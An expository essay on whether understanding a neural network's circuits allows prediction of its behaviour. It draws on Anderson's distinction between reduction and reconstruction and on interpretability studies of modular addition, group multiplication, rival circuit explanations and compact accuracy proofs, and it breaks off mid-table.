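# Whether understanding a neural network's circuits lets us predict its behaviour

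## Reduction, reconstruction and what counts as predicting a network

A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, called weights. Engineers start with random weights, feed the network examples and let a training procedure gradually adjust the weights to improve its outputs. The finished network may translate Spanish or play Go better than any person, but no one wrote down the method it uses, and usually no one knows it. Mechanistic interpretability is the field that tries to recover such methods by examining the network's internal parts. Much of the work consists of finding circuits, where a circuit is the subset of parts, and the connections between them, that carries out one task, such as completing a sentence about a country with the name of its capital.

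Many researchers hope that understanding a network's circuits will let them predict what it will do on inputs nobody has tried. This seems reasonable because the weights determine everything the network does, but knowing what determines a behaviour is not the same as being able to predict it. Physicists encountered this problem in ordinary matter decades before anyone looked for circuits in neural networks.

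### Anderson's argument

In *More Is Different*, Anderson (1972) accepted, as he thought nearly every working scientist did, that one set of fundamental laws governs all ordinary matter, including living bodies. He objected to the conclusion people drew from this, that only the study of those laws is fundamental science and the rest is application. That conclusion confuses reduction with reconstruction. Reduction means explaining an observed behaviour by the lower-level parts that produce it. Reconstruction means starting from those parts and deriving behaviour that nobody has yet observed. Anderson argued that a science can be able to reduce without being able to reconstruct.

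He wrote that scale and complexity get in the way. He meant that although electrodynamics and quantum theory still govern large objects, a large collection of particles has properties that scientists can't work out by simply extrapolating from a few particles, so they need new concepts to describe it. For example, a chemist who knew only the laws of physics would still have most of chemistry left to discover, even though chemistry obeys those laws.

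His example begins with ammonia. Chemists draw the molecule as a pyramid, with a negatively charged nitrogen atom at the top and three positively charged hydrogens at the base, which ought to give it a negative end and a positive end. Quantum mechanics seems to rule this out, because a state that does not change in time must have the same symmetry as the laws that govern it, and those laws are the same for the pyramid and its mirror image. The nitrogen tunnels through the triangle of hydrogens and inverts the pyramid about 30 billion times a second, and the unchanging state is an equal mixture of the two pyramids, with no negative end.

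Hydrogen phosphide, which is twice as heavy as ammonia, turns inside out at a tenth of the rate. Phosphorus trifluoride is heavier still, and nobody had measured it turning inside out when Anderson wrote. A sugar molecule has about 40 atoms, and every sugar molecule made by a living organism twists in the same direction and never flips. The same laws apply to sugar as to ammonia, but because the sugar molecule is so much bigger, a physicist has to give up the symmetrical description and treat the direction of the twist as a plain fact about the molecule. Anderson calls this broken symmetry.

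Such behaviour is hard to derive because, strictly speaking, it becomes sharp only in the limit of infinitely many particles. Someone using a computer to derive it from the fundamental laws would have to solve a problem with infinitely many bodies and then apply the answer to a finite object, and Anderson thought both steps impossible. Physicists usually observe the phenomenon first, guess a higher-level description of it, and then check the guess against the laws.

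Superconductivity, the complete loss of electrical resistance in some very cold materials, shows how long it can take to get from known laws to an explanation. *Philip Warren Anderson*, a memoir of the physicist by Chandra, Coleman and Yu (2025), dates the discovery to 1911 and the theory that explained it to 1957. By Anderson's count, physicists had every law they needed for thirty of those years. McKenzie (2025), in *Emergence*, a review that ranges from physics to computer science, stresses how much existing measurements guided that theory. Most new states of matter surprised theorists who already knew the relevant laws. McKenzie lists a few that theorists did predict, in every case from a simplified model at a level between the atoms and the bulk material rather than from the full equations for a particular compound. A circuit is also a simplified description at an intermediate level,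 so the record in physics offers some encouragement to people who want to predict with circuits. It is also a warning, because physicists have rarely found the right intermediate description before seeing the behaviour.

Anderson called synthesis "all but impossible", and he offered examples and a mechanism but no proof that reconstruction must fail. McKenzie complains that writers conflate "hard to predict in practice" with "impossible to predict in principle", and he reports a result that counts against the stronger reading. The philosopher Jeremy Butterfield worked through four systems with new and robust large-scale properties and showed rigorously that the higher-level theory does reduce to the lower-level one, so a property can be new and still be derivable. Anderson also thought that taking things apart was worthwhile. He doubted that Brian Josephson would have discovered his effect,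 a quantum interference between superconductors, without the idea of broken symmetry. Chandra and colleagues recount that Josephson, then a student at Anderson's Cambridge lectures, brought along calculations of how pairs of electrons would tunnel, a prediction that became possible once physicists had the right concept.

### What a network is made of

Most current language models are transformers, networks that handle text as a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words). The network turns each token into a list of numbers and passes the lists through a stack of layers, each of which computes new lists from the previous ones. Attention heads and neurons do most of the computation within a layer. Attention heads copy information from some positions in the input to others, for example from "France" to the last word of "the capital of France is". Neurons transform the information at each position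 separately. After the final layer, the network outputs a probability for every possible next token. The numbers the layers compute, called activations, change with each input, while the network's weights stay the same.

Most neurons and attention heads do more than one job, which makes them inconvenient units of explanation. The review *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025) collects evidence that single neurons and attention heads respond to several unrelated things, and that some of what a network represents may spread over several layers. Researchers therefore look for features. A feature is a direction in the network's internal activity that stands for something, such as "this is a French word". A direction is a pattern across many neurons, present to a greater or lesser degree. A layer can hold more features than it has neurons if their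 directions are nearly, but not exactly, at right angles to one another. This is called superposition. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues, 2025) points out that people also use "feature" for the thing in the outside world, such as the Golden Gate Bridge itself. The difference matters for prediction because a researcher can be right about which pattern drives an output and wrong about what the pattern stands for.

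Researchers find out what a component does by interfering with it. In an ablation, they remove or neutralise the component, often by setting its activations to zero, and see how the output changes. In an interchange intervention, they copy an internal value from one run of the model into another. Suppose a researcher runs a model on "the capital of Italy is", saves one component's activations, and inserts them while the model processes "the capital of France is". If the answer moves from "Paris" towards "Rome", that component carries information about which country the prompt names. As Sharkey and colleagues note, the experiment reveals only what differs between the two prompts. It can't detect what they share, including the fact that the answer should be a city.

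Every such experiment uses a particular set of inputs. Inputs like those used to train the network or to find the circuit are in-distribution. Out-of-distribution inputs differ from these systematically, for example by being longer, being in another language, or combining facts that never appeared together. An account of a circuit can fit every in-distribution input and still be wrong about out-of-distribution ones.

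### A system that anyone can run

Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, call neural networks a prime example of the pitfalls of reductionism. A researcher with access to a model knows its architecture and all its weights, can take exact measurements and repeat experiments perfectly, and can change any internal value to any precision. Ayonrinde and Jaburi compare this to a physicist who knows the fundamental particles and forces perfectly and can move each atom at will. Yet researchers still do not understand neural networks and have to study them by experiment.

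Networks differ in one respect from every case in Anderson's article. His physicist knows the laws of a solid but cannot compute what all its electrons do. A network is already a computation, so running it on an input produces its actual behaviour rather than a simulation of it. A single input often takes less than a second, which makes it easy to reconstruct the network's behaviour one output at a time.

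For chatbots and similar products, Ayonrinde and Jaburi distinguish the model, which turns an input into a set of probabilities, from the system people use, which picks tokens from those probabilities, often at random, and may also use search engines or other programs. One run shows what the model does with a given input, but it is only one sample of what the system might do.

Predicting a network's behaviour is only of interest when the prediction does something that running the network does not. If a run counted as a prediction, anyone with a copy of the network could predict it perfectly, and understanding its circuits would add nothing. There seem to be three ways for a prediction to do something a run does not.

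Predicting a network's behaviour from an explanation can take less computation than running the network, but not if the explanation reproduces every activation exactly, because it would then be the network over again. Drawing on the philosopher Daniel Wilkenfeld, Ayonrinde and Jaburi connect understanding with compression. On their account, a person understands a set of observations when a shorter description lets them recover the data or anticipate new data. For an ideal pendulum, one equation and the starting conditions replace an endless table of positions. Shortness isn't sufficient, since a zip file is shorter than the original but teaches nobody anything, and shortening an explanation also makes it less accurate. How much accuracy to give up depends on the purpose, and someone who must guarantee that a system is safe can give up much less than someone who wants to adjust its tone slightly.

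It can also cover inputs that nobody has run. A model with a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens has about 10^47 possible prompts of just ten tokens. A researcher can run any one of them but not all of them, and a person worried about a rare failure does not know which to choose. Running the model on some prompts cannot rule out that it does something terrible on another.

A prediction can also be general and hold for a whole class of inputs. For example, "The model looks up the capital of whichever country came last" covers every sentence about countries, including those where the last country is the wrong one to use, while "The model will complete this sentence with 'Paris'" covers only one sentence. A single well-chosen counterexample can refute the general prediction.

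### Four things that researchers call prediction

The word "prediction" is ambiguous in this field because machine learning engineers use it for any output of a network, even the label it gives a photograph. The position paper *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (Lee, Liu and colleagues, May 2026) distinguishes this from prediction in the scientific sense, where a person states what should happen under given conditions and could be wrong. Even within the scientific sense, people who study networks use the word to mean at least four different things.

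Often they mean **the effect of an intervention**. A researcher predicts that ablating a certain attention head will stop the model from naming the right capital, then ablates it and checks. Circuit studies rely heavily on this sort of test because it separates parts that cause a behaviour from parts that merely accompany it. But Sharkey and colleagues warn that intervening on a model can push it outside the conditions of its training and bring out unusual behaviour, so the result may be poor evidence about the intact model. Lee and colleagues add three complaints about interventions on features in practice: one intervention may disturb several behaviours, the same intervention may work on one input and fail on a very similar one, and several distinct features may all appear to drive a single behaviour, with no principled way to pick out the real cause.

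Most people outside the field would take "predicting a network" to mean predicting **the output on a new input**, with the network itself unchanged. The difficulty depends almost entirely on how new the input is. Another sentence built on the same template as those used to find the circuit is a mild test, while one that breaks the template is a severe test because it may activate parts of the network that the circuit leaves out.

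Forecasting **whether an output will be correct** differs from forecasting the output itself, because correctness depends on the world as well as on the network. A forecaster can do well without being able to name the output, by finding some sign in the activations that tends to accompany mistakes. Sharkey and colleagues cite work that found internal signatures of how likely a model is to hallucinate, that is, to state falsehoods fluently. Such a signature can help predict mistakes whether or not it is part of the mechanism that produces them.

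The remaining kind concerns **which general rule the model will follow** when its training is consistent with more than one. In a thought experiment from Lee and colleagues, a model translates the English "the doctor", which has no gender, into Spanish, which requires either "el doctor" or "la doctora". The model's training examples contain only male doctors and no men in any other profession, and one neuron makes it choose "el". On one reading, the neuron detects doctors, so the model infers gender from profession and is biased. On the other, the neuron detects men, so the model uses the gender given in the sentence. Both readings fit every training example. They differ only on an out-of-distribution input, such as a sentence about a woman who is a doctor, where the model would choose "el" on the first reading but not on the second.

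Knowing the training data will not settle such cases either, because a model may not use a shortcut that the data allows. Lee and colleagues recall a well-known flaw in datasets for natural language inference, the task of judging whether one sentence follows from another. A model could often get the answer right after seeing only one of the two sentences. Srikanth and Rudinger found in 2022 that models which had seen both sentences did not necessarily rely on this shortcut, so whether a given model used it had to be checked in the model.

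Success at one of these four tasks does not carry over to the others. A researcher may know which head to ablate to spoil an answer about France without knowing what the model will do with a country that changed its capital last year. Flagging wrong answers reliably does not require being able to describe the rule behind the right ones. It helps to know which of the four tasks the researchers tested, and on what inputs, when reading any claim that a circuit "predicts" a model's behaviour.

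### Prediction as the test of an explanation

Sharkey and colleagues define the field's goal partly in terms of prediction. They say that understanding a network's decision-making process means being able to use knowledge of its mechanisms to predict its behaviour successfully, "even on arbitrary inputs", or to achieve other practical goals with the network. Predicting behaviour on arbitrary inputs is a much stricter standard than in-distribution accuracy, but the second option makes the definition easier to meet. A team that could reliably steer a model away from an unwanted behaviour, but couldn't predict anything else about it, would count as understanding the model under the second option and not the first. Both abilities are worth having, but only the first amounts to reconstruction in Anderson's sense.

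The same review treats prediction as the way to check any explanation. Researchers break the network into parts, propose a role for each part, and then test whether the proposal makes good predictions. For example, they might predict how strongly a component will respond to new inputs, design an input that should fool the network, or build a replacement part by hand and see whether the network still works. One team built such a replacement for curve detectors, the parts of an image network that respond to curved lines. Sharkey and colleagues concede that researchers have often skipped this check and presented hypotheses as conclusions, and they list interpretations that looked convincing but later turned out to be false.

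The review also suggests that predicting a model in new situations is difficult, "arguably impossible", without understanding its internals. That seems too strong. People predict each other and their pets fairly well without knowing anything about neurons, and someone who has watched a model answer a thousand questions may predict its next answer quite well. The claim is more plausible for rare behaviours that never appeared in those answers, which are the cases it is mainly meant to cover.

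Lee and colleagues set three requirements that an interpretation must meet before anyone uses it to evaluate a model. It must be falsifiable, meaning that some test could show it to be wrong; reproducible, meaning that other runs and slightly altered inputs lead to the same mechanism; and predictive. The example of the Spanish doctor shows why the third is needed. Both readings of the neuron are reproducible in the training data, and only their different predictions for new sentences can decide between them. Lee and colleagues also grade four families of methods against the requirements, and none meets all three. On predictiveness, they mark two as "maybe" and two as failing. These grades are the researchers' own judgement, not experimental results, and do not cover circuit analysis.

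Some researchers do not treat prediction as the final measure of an explanation. Ayonrinde and Jaburi compare a forecast without an explanation to the word of an oracle, which people can trust only because of its track record. They judge an explanation by its faithfulness, the degree to which it matches what the network computes, and they require its intermediate steps to match as well as its outputs. Williams and colleagues, who are less strict, doubt that a network has one true breakdown into parts. They would judge any proposed breakdown by how well it supports causal understanding, prediction and intervention for the purpose at hand.

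The two sides disagree less than they seem to, because each identifies a real way to fail. A forecast can succeed for reasons unrelated to the circuit, such as when the forecaster has simply seen many of the network's answers. An explanation can also be faithful at every step on the inputs where researchers checked it, yet not cover the rest of the network's behaviour. Ayonrinde and Jaburi themselves define faithfulness over a particular distribution of data, and they accept that accurate low-level explanations may be difficult or even impossible to turn into higher-level ones. A successful forecast counts in favour of a circuit only if the forecaster used the circuit and did better than a forecaster without it. Sharkey and colleagues call for comparisons of this kind, against fair alternatives and on tasks that weren't chosen to suit the method. In early 2025 they found that few studies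 had made them.

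## A small network that does modular addition

Modular addition is addition that wraps around, as hours do on a clock. Three hours after ten o'clock is one o'clock, so 10 + 3 = 1 modulo 12. Researchers have analysed the small networks that learn this task more thoroughly than they have almost any others, so if understanding a network's circuits helps predict its behaviour, it should help here.

In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability* (2023), Nanda, Chan and colleagues trained transformers to add modulo 113. The network receives two whole numbers from 0 to 112, followed by an equals sign, and has to output the remainder when their sum is divided by 113. For 100 and 20, the right answer is 7. The main network had a single layer with four attention heads and 512 neurons. Nanda and colleagues trained it on 30% of the 113 × 113 = 12,769 possible pairs of numbers and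 kept the rest for testing. It memorised the training pairs early on but did badly on the others. After about 10,000 passes through the training data, its accuracy on the other pairs climbed to nearly 100%, a delayed jump called grokking. By then the network must have learned some general method of adding, and Nanda and colleagues worked out what it was.

### Addition by angles

The network first turns each number into an angle. At frequency k, the number a becomes the angle 2πka/113, so that counting from 0 up to 113 goes round a circle k times. The network stores each angle as a cosine and a sine. To add two angles x and y in this form, it uses two identities from school trigonometry:

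cos(x + y) = cos x cos y − sin x sin y

sin(x + y) = sin x cos y + cos x sin y

Both identities require multiplying a number that depends on a by a number that depends on b. Attention heads can do this, because a head multiplies how strongly it attends to a position by the information it copies from there. The neurons finish combining the angles.

In the last step, the network gives every possible answer c a score and outputs the answer with the highest one. The score is a weighted sum over a few frequencies, where αₖ is the weight on frequency k and p is 113:

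score(c) = Σ αₖ cos(2πk(a + b − c)/p)

A cosine reaches its maximum of 1 when its angle is a whole number of turns. Here that happens only if a + b − c is a multiple of p, which means that c is the right answer.

A smaller case shows why the network needs more than one frequency. If p = 7, a = 5 and b = 4, the sum is 9, so the right answer is 2. The table gives each answer's score at frequencies 1, 2 and 3, and the total when all three have a weight of 1.

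| Answer c | k = 1 | k = 2 | k = 3 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.22 | −0.90 | 0.62 | −0.5 |
| 1 | 0.62 | −0.22 | −0.90 | −0.5 |
| **2** | **1** | **1** | **1** | **3** |
| 3 | 0.62 | −0.22 | −0.90 | −0.5 |
| 4 | −0.22 | −0.90 | 0.62 | −0.5 |
| 5 | −0.90 | 0.62 | −0.22 | −0.5 |
| 6 | −0.90 | 0.62 | −0.22 | −0.5 |

With k = 1 alone, the right answer still has the highest score, but its neighbours 1 and 3 score 0.62, and a little noise in the network could put one of them ahead. With all three frequencies, the right answer scores 3 and every other answer scores −0.5.

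The wrong answers tie exactly because 7 has only three distinct frequencies and the example uses all of them. For 113 there are 56, and the main network used five of them (14, 35, 41, 42 and 52). With so many possible answers, a single frequency also separates the right answer from the wrong ones much less clearly. At frequency 14, an answer that is off by 8 scores 0.998, almost as much as the right one. At frequency 35 the same answer scores −0.990, so the two frequencies together rule it out. An answer that is off by 16 scores high at both, so lowering its combined score takes a third frequency, 52.

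### The evidence for the algorithm

Nanda and colleagues fitted the formula to the network's scores for every answer to every pair, about 1.4 million numbers. The formula had only five adjustable weights, yet it explained 95% of the variation in the scores. When they replaced the network's scores with the formula's, the loss, a measure of how far the outputs are from perfect, fell from 2.4 × 10⁻⁷ to 4.7 × 10⁻⁸. The part of the scores that the formula did not capture was therefore slightly harmful overall.

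The same frequencies appeared inside the network. For 433 of the 512 neurons, a simple combination of sines and cosines at a single frequency explained over 85% of the neuron's variation. When Nanda and colleagues replaced the activations of all 433 with these combinations, the loss rose by 3% and the accuracy did not change. Removing any one of the five frequencies from the scores made the loss much worse, while keeping only the five reduced it by 70%.

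Four more networks of the same design, trained from different random starting weights, used the same algorithm with three or four frequencies each, but the frequencies differed between networks. The algorithm doesn't determine which frequencies a network will learn, so the researchers had to read them off the weights after training.

### What follows from the formula

In the ablations, researchers successfully predicted the effect of an intervention. They can also use the formula to predict the output on a new input, such as 7 for 100 + 20, but anyone who knows that the network gets nearly all of its test pairs right could predict the same answer without looking inside it. There is also little new to predict, because the network can't read numbers above 112 and a computer can run all 12,769 pairs in moments.

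The formula cannot predict which pairs a network gets wrong, though that would be a more useful prediction. In the formula, the scores depend on a, b and c only through a + b − c, so changing the pair moves the same scores to different answers. In the example with p = 7, the right answer scores 3.5 more than the others whether the pair is 5 and 4 or 6 and 6. A network that followed the formula exactly would get every pair right by the same margin. In a real network the margins vary, and any errors come from the few per cent of the scores that the formula leaves out.

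The circuit is more informative about training. Nanda and colleagues measured how well saved copies of the main network performed with only the five frequencies, and how well without them. The network spent about 1,400 passes through the data memorising. Over the next 8,000, the addition circuit grew steadily, although accuracy on the test pairs barely changed. Training then removed what the network had memorised, and test accuracy jumped. Someone who had known what to measure would have seen the new ability coming thousands of passes ahead.

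But the researchers learned which frequencies to track from the finished network. According to the review *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), researchers usually derive such measures from a completed mechanism and then apply them to earlier copies of the network. To avoid this, Nanda and colleagues suggest tracking all 56 frequencies and taking the largest effect, but they concede that they could not have predicted when the jump would happen.

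The same review reports bolder predictions by Varma and colleagues in 2023. They explained grokking as a competition between a memorising circuit and a general one. Training penalises large weights, and the general circuit can produce equally confident answers with smaller ones, so training favours it if there is enough data. From this they predicted two behaviours, and then found both. In ungrokking, a network that has learned the general method loses it after further training on too few examples. In semi-grokking, the delayed jump reaches only partial accuracy. These predictions are closer to reconstruction in Anderson's sense than anything the formula provides, because running the existing network would not have revealed either behaviour. But Varma and colleagues did not need the trigonometry to make them, only the fact that two circuits compete and one is more efficient.

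### The Clock and the Pizza

A network can also place numbers on circles and add them by a different method. In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) trained transformers to add modulo 59. In one version, attention worked normally and the network used the algorithm that Nanda and colleagues had described, which Zhong and colleagues call the Clock. In the other, they fixed attention to weight every position equally. That network could not use attention to multiply, but it also learned to add perfectly.

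It did so with an algorithm they call the Pizza, which starts by averaging the two points on the circle. The average lies somewhere inside the circle, on a line through the centre that depends only on the sum of the two numbers. Each possible answer thus owns a pair of opposite slices, and the network has to work out which pair the point has landed in. Its neurons do this by doubling the direction of the point, which gives the sum of the two angles. At each frequency the score is the Clock's score multiplied by an extra factor:

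|cos(πk(a − b)/p)| × cos(2πk(a + b − c)/p)

The extra factor is how far the average is from the centre. When two numbers are close together on the circle, their average is near the rim, and the network can easily classify it into the right slice. This is harder when the numbers are on nearly opposite sides, because their average is then near the centre, where all the slices meet.

To compare the formulas, Zhong and colleagues kept only one circle of the second network at a time. The Clock formula explained about 75% of the variation in the network's scores, and the Pizza formula about 99%. Someone who had tried only the Clock might have taken 75% for a good first approximation and attributed the rest to noise. Even the Pizza formula was an incomplete explanation. *Modular addition without black-boxes* (2024) points out that Zhong and colleagues confirmed that the neurons double the direction,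 by listing the neurons' outputs for every input, but didn't explain how the neurons do it.

The Pizza formula, unlike the Clock formula, predicts that errors are more likely on some pairs than others. With p = 7 and k = 1 again, the right answer leads the runner-up by 0.34 for 5 + 4, but by only 0.08 for 5 + 2, where the numbers are almost opposite each other on the circle. Zhong and colleagues saw this pattern in the stripped-down networks. With one circle left, the Pizza network got 32.8% of pairs right, and its accuracy fell to zero at certain values of a − b, as the formula predicts. The Clock network's accuracy did not depend on a − b. With three circles, the Pizza network's accuracy rose to 91.4%, because numbers that are nearly opposite on one circle are closer together on another. The Clock network's accuracy reached 100%.

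After the same treatment, the Clock network's score for the right answer varied with a + b, although it should be constant under the formula. Zhong and colleagues suspect that the network's last step, reading off the answer, was imperfect. This variation, which the formula does not capture, is the kind of detail that determines which pairs a damaged network gets wrong.

In the intact networks, both algorithms gave the right answer for every pair, so the researchers could tell them apart only by looking at the scores behind the answers or by interfering with the networks and seeing what happened.

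Zhong and colleagues also varied the strength of attention gradually and found a fairly sharp boundary. Networks with attention stronger than this learned the Clock, while the rest learned the Pizza. Wider networks needed stronger attention to learn the Clock. So one can guess a network's algorithm from its design, but only if the network arranges the numbers in circles. By the researchers' measure, 34% of their one-layer transformers that added perfectly had done so, compared with no more than 12% of those with two to four layers.

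*Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) describes the two algorithms as versions of one procedure, an approximate form of the Chinese remainder theorem. In a Pizza network for p = 59, one group of neurons gives higher scores to answers spaced about four apart. Other groups do the same with other spacings, and the right answer is the one that scores highly in every group. The same pattern appears in a Clock network. This more general description fits both networks, but it omits the extra factor that lets a researcher identify the Pizza network's weak pairs.

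### The dispute over group multiplication

Different networks use the Clock and Pizza algorithms. For a related task, researchers gave different explanations of the same kind of network. The task is to combine two permutations, or rearrangements, of five objects into the single permutation that results from doing one after the other. There are 120 such permutations, so there are 14,400 pairs. Mathematicians call a set of operations that combine in this way a group. Addition modulo 113 is another example.

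Chughtai, Chan and Nanda proposed in *A Toy Model of Universality* (2023) that these networks generalise the trick with angles. A matrix, which is a square table of numbers, can represent each permutation, so that multiplying two matrices corresponds to combining their permutations. On their account, the network looks up the matrices for its two inputs, multiplies them, and gives the highest score to the permutation whose matrix matches the product. In networks that added modulo 113, the scores implied by this account explained 95 to 98% of the variation in the actual scores. In one of their networks for permutations of five objects, they explained 59%.

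Stander, Yu and colleagues reproduced the set-up in *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets* (2023) and came to a different conclusion. They found no sign that the networks multiplied matrices, except in one trivial case where the matrix is a single number. Instead, almost every neuron sorted permutations into sets called cosets. For example, a neuron might track whether the combined permutation sends object 1 to position 5. Each input contributes a number to that neuron, and the two numbers cancel when the answer is yes. Twenty-five such yes-or-no facts are enough to identify any permutation of five objects.

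Most of the evidence that the networks use matrices was equally consistent with their using cosets. For instance, the networks' scores correlated with a quantity calculated from the matrices, but Stander and colleagues proved that counting shared cosets produces a similar correlation. They therefore tested their own account with interventions. If all that matters is whether the two contributions cancel, reversing the sign of both should do no harm, while reversing only one should ruin accuracy. Across 128 networks, accuracy stayed at 100% when both signs were reversed and fell to 0% when only one was.

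In their most striking test, Stander and colleagues changed the neurons' output rule. The original rule passes on positive numbers and turns negative ones into zero, which discards half of the cases where the contributions fail to cancel. If the coset account is right, a rule that keeps a number's size and drops its sign should work better, even though the network never trained with it. With the new rule, accuracy was perfect and the loss fell, which in their view the matrix account gives no reason to expect.

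The results of these interventions turned out to be only weak evidence for the coset account, although contrary results would have counted heavily against it. Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, ran the same interventions on a network that they knew the coset account could not fit, and the results went in the same direction.

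Wu and colleagues concluded that both earlier teams had described individual neurons correctly but missed how the neurons work together. In their account, the matrices shuffle a small set of arrows among themselves, and each neuron handles one pair of those arrows. Both the matrix pattern and the coset pattern follow from this. To test the account, they tried to use it to prove the accuracy of each of 100 newly trained networks, and failed for roughly half. Many of those networks departed from the account in ways the researchers could identify. All 100 still showed both patterns the earlier teams had reported.

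### Counting the explanations that fit

In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) checked whether better tests would leave only one explanation. They used networks small enough to search the candidates by computer. Their first example computes XOR, a function that outputs 1 when exactly one of its two inputs is 1. The network has two inputs, two layers of three neurons and one output.

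They first searched for circuits by deleting every neuron and connection outside each candidate and checking whether the remainder still computed XOR perfectly. 85 circuits passed. They then tried to interpret each neuron as a logic gate such as AND or OR, accepting only interpretations that agreed with the neuron's activations throughout. They found 45,543 interpretations in total, an average of more than 500 per circuit.

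Starting from the algorithm did not solve the problem. Méloux and colleagues wrote down two ways of building XOR from simpler gates and looked for neurons that could act as each gate. They tested every match with interchange interventions, checking whether the output changed as the algorithm required. They found 159 matches with perfect results, including matches for both algorithms.

The median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 in networks with two neurons per layer to 910,000 in networks with five. No network in this experiment had only one. Training a network on several logic functions at once reduced the number, up to about four functions, presumably because the network had less spare capacity.

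These totals overstate the disagreement somewhat, since they count the same algorithm in two places as two explanations. It is also unclear how well they carry over to large language models, which are much bigger but perform far more tasks. Méloux and colleagues accept that their networks are toy models, but argue that anyone who expects the problem to disappear in larger networks should show why. In a larger network that distinguished handwritten zeros from ones, they found 3,209 circuits in the last few layers alone.

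They also ask whether it matters. The Lagrangian and Hamiltonian formulations of classical mechanics describe motion in different terms but predict the same results, and physicists accept both. A researcher who only wants accurate predictions can use any of several equivalent explanations.

### When rival explanations predict different behaviour

The choice between rival explanations matters for prediction only if they disagree about something outside the tests they have all passed. They can't disagree about an intact network's answers if each of them reproduces its answer to every possible input. The modular addition and permutation networks answer essentially every pair correctly, so a person can believe the wrong explanation of such a network and never make a wrong prediction about its output.

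Rival explanations can still lead to different predictions about a network that someone has altered. Each of the 85 XOR circuits can produce the behaviour on its own. A researcher who had found only one of them might expect damaging it to destroy the behaviour, but the network might behave as before because there are so many alternatives.

Accounts of a circuit can also differ on what training will produce. Chughtai and colleagues had noticed that networks learned one family of matrices much more often than another of the same size, but their account didn't explain why. According to Wu and colleagues, a complete circuit needs at least 25 neurons for the common family and at least 100 for the rare one, which would explain the difference. Ranking the families by the number of arrows they need gives the order of frequency that Chughtai and colleagues had observed, while ranking them by matrix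 size does not. Wu and colleagues already knew that order when they explained it, but the same reasoning would give a testable prediction for a group that nobody has tried.

The remaining way to tell rival explanations apart is to test an input outside the set on which they make the same predictions, such as the sentence about a female doctor that separates two explanations of a translation model. This can't be done for the addition network because that set already includes all 12,769 possible pairs, but a language model always has untried prompts.

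## Proving a small network's accuracy from an explanation of it

Some networks, unlike the one that does modular addition, have too many possible inputs to run them all. An explanation of how such a network works might replace the missing runs, and the strictest test of whether it can is a proof. In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) used a network's weights and an explanation of how it works to prove that its accuracy over all possible inputs is at least a certain percentage. They wanted the proof to take far less computation than running every input, because otherwise the explanation would contribute nothing.

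Such a proof is reconstruction in Anderson's sense. It is also a harder test than an ablation that sets the unexplained parts to zero, because Gross and colleagues must assume that those parts take whatever values would lower accuracy most.

### Finding the largest number

The network receives a sequence of four whole numbers from 0 to 63 and has to output the largest. There are 64⁴ = 16,777,216 possible sequences. Gross and colleagues trained 151 networks from different random starting weights, each on 384,000 random sequences, which is less than 2.5% of the total. On average, the networks got 99.92% of all sequences right.

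Each network is a transformer with one layer, one attention head and no neurons. The head gives each number an attention score and divides its attention according to the scores. Raising a number by one raises its score by about 1.24, which multiplies its share of the attention by about 3.4. In the sequence 30, 12, 50, 20, the 50 therefore gets almost all the attention. If the 30 were a 49, the 50 would get about 77% and the 49 about 23%. The head then copies what it attends to, so the 50 gets the highest score as an answer.

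The rest of the network's computation has little effect on its accuracy. When Gross and colleagues removed the part of the attention score that depends on a number's position, the average accuracy was 99.93%. A direct path from the last number to the output, which bypasses the head, has only a slight effect. The head copies numbers below about 7 unreliably, but this can only cause errors in sequences that contain no larger number, roughly 2,400 of the 16.8 million.

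The explanation is that the network attends to the largest number and copies it. The question is what minimum accuracy this explanation lets us prove.

### Three proofs

Each proof has two parts. The first is a general argument that a certain calculation on the weights of any network of this design gives a figure no higher than the network's true accuracy. The second is that calculation, carried out for a particular network. The calculation makes up nearly all of the proof, so Gross and colleagues measure a proof's length by counting its arithmetic operations.

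The brute-force proof runs the network on every sequence. It takes about 2⁴⁷ (140 trillion) operations and gives the exact accuracy without using any explanation of the network.

The second proof is called cubic because the computation it requires grows with the cube of the vocabulary size. In the sequence 30, 12, 50, 20, the 30 and the 12 are distractors that might lead the network to a wrong answer. The head's output is a weighted average of what it copies from each position, so for any wrong answer, one distractor does at least as much harm as the other. Replacing the less harmful one with a second copy of the more harmful one can't reduce the harm. If the network gets 30, 30, 50, 20 and 12, 12, 50, 20 right in every order of the first three numbers, it must also get 30, 12, 50, 20 right.

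The proof therefore needs to check only sequences with at most three different numbers: the largest, the last, and one distractor, which may be repeated. Gross and colleagues also avoid checking every order by assuming an arrangement at least as unfavourable as any real one. About 179,000 cases remain.

Gross and colleagues then count the sequences that these cases cover. Suppose the largest number is 50, the last is 20, and 45 of the 50 smaller numbers pass the check as repeated distractors. The two distractors can then take 45 × 45 pairs of values, and the 50 can be in any of the first three positions, which gives 6,075 guaranteed sequences out of 7,500. They have to count the other 1,425 as errors, even if the network answers them correctly. Adding up all the cases proves that the average accuracy is at least 95.3%, and takes about a four-millionth of the work that brute force would.

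To shorten the proof further, they have to stop checking each distractor against each pair of largest and last numbers. They rely instead on the explanation that attention depends on a number's size and hardly at all on the last number in the sequence. This lets them group together all distractors well below the largest number and assume the worst effect that copying any of them could have. They also replace the direct route's contribution with the most harmful one that any last number could make. This "sub-cubic" proof takes about a sixteenth as many operations as the cubic one, but it guarantees only 70.2% accuracy.

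Choosing the worst case for each part separately can produce combinations that never occur. If one part of a score adds y and another subtracts y, where y is between 0 and 10, the sum is always 0. But adding the lowest value of each part, 0 and −10, gives −10. Gross and colleagues reduce this problem by moving the average of one part into the other before looking for the worst values. Without that step, the sub-cubic guarantee drops to 34.9%.

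They repeated the exercise with longer sequences. The table gives the average guaranteed accuracy and the approximate number of operations for sequences of K numbers.

| Proof | K = 4 | K = 10 | K = 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brute force | 99.9% (2⁴⁷) | 99.9% (2⁸⁶) | 99.5% (2¹⁴⁸) |
| Cubic | 95.3% (2²⁵) | 91.4% (2²⁸) | 88.4% (2²⁹) |
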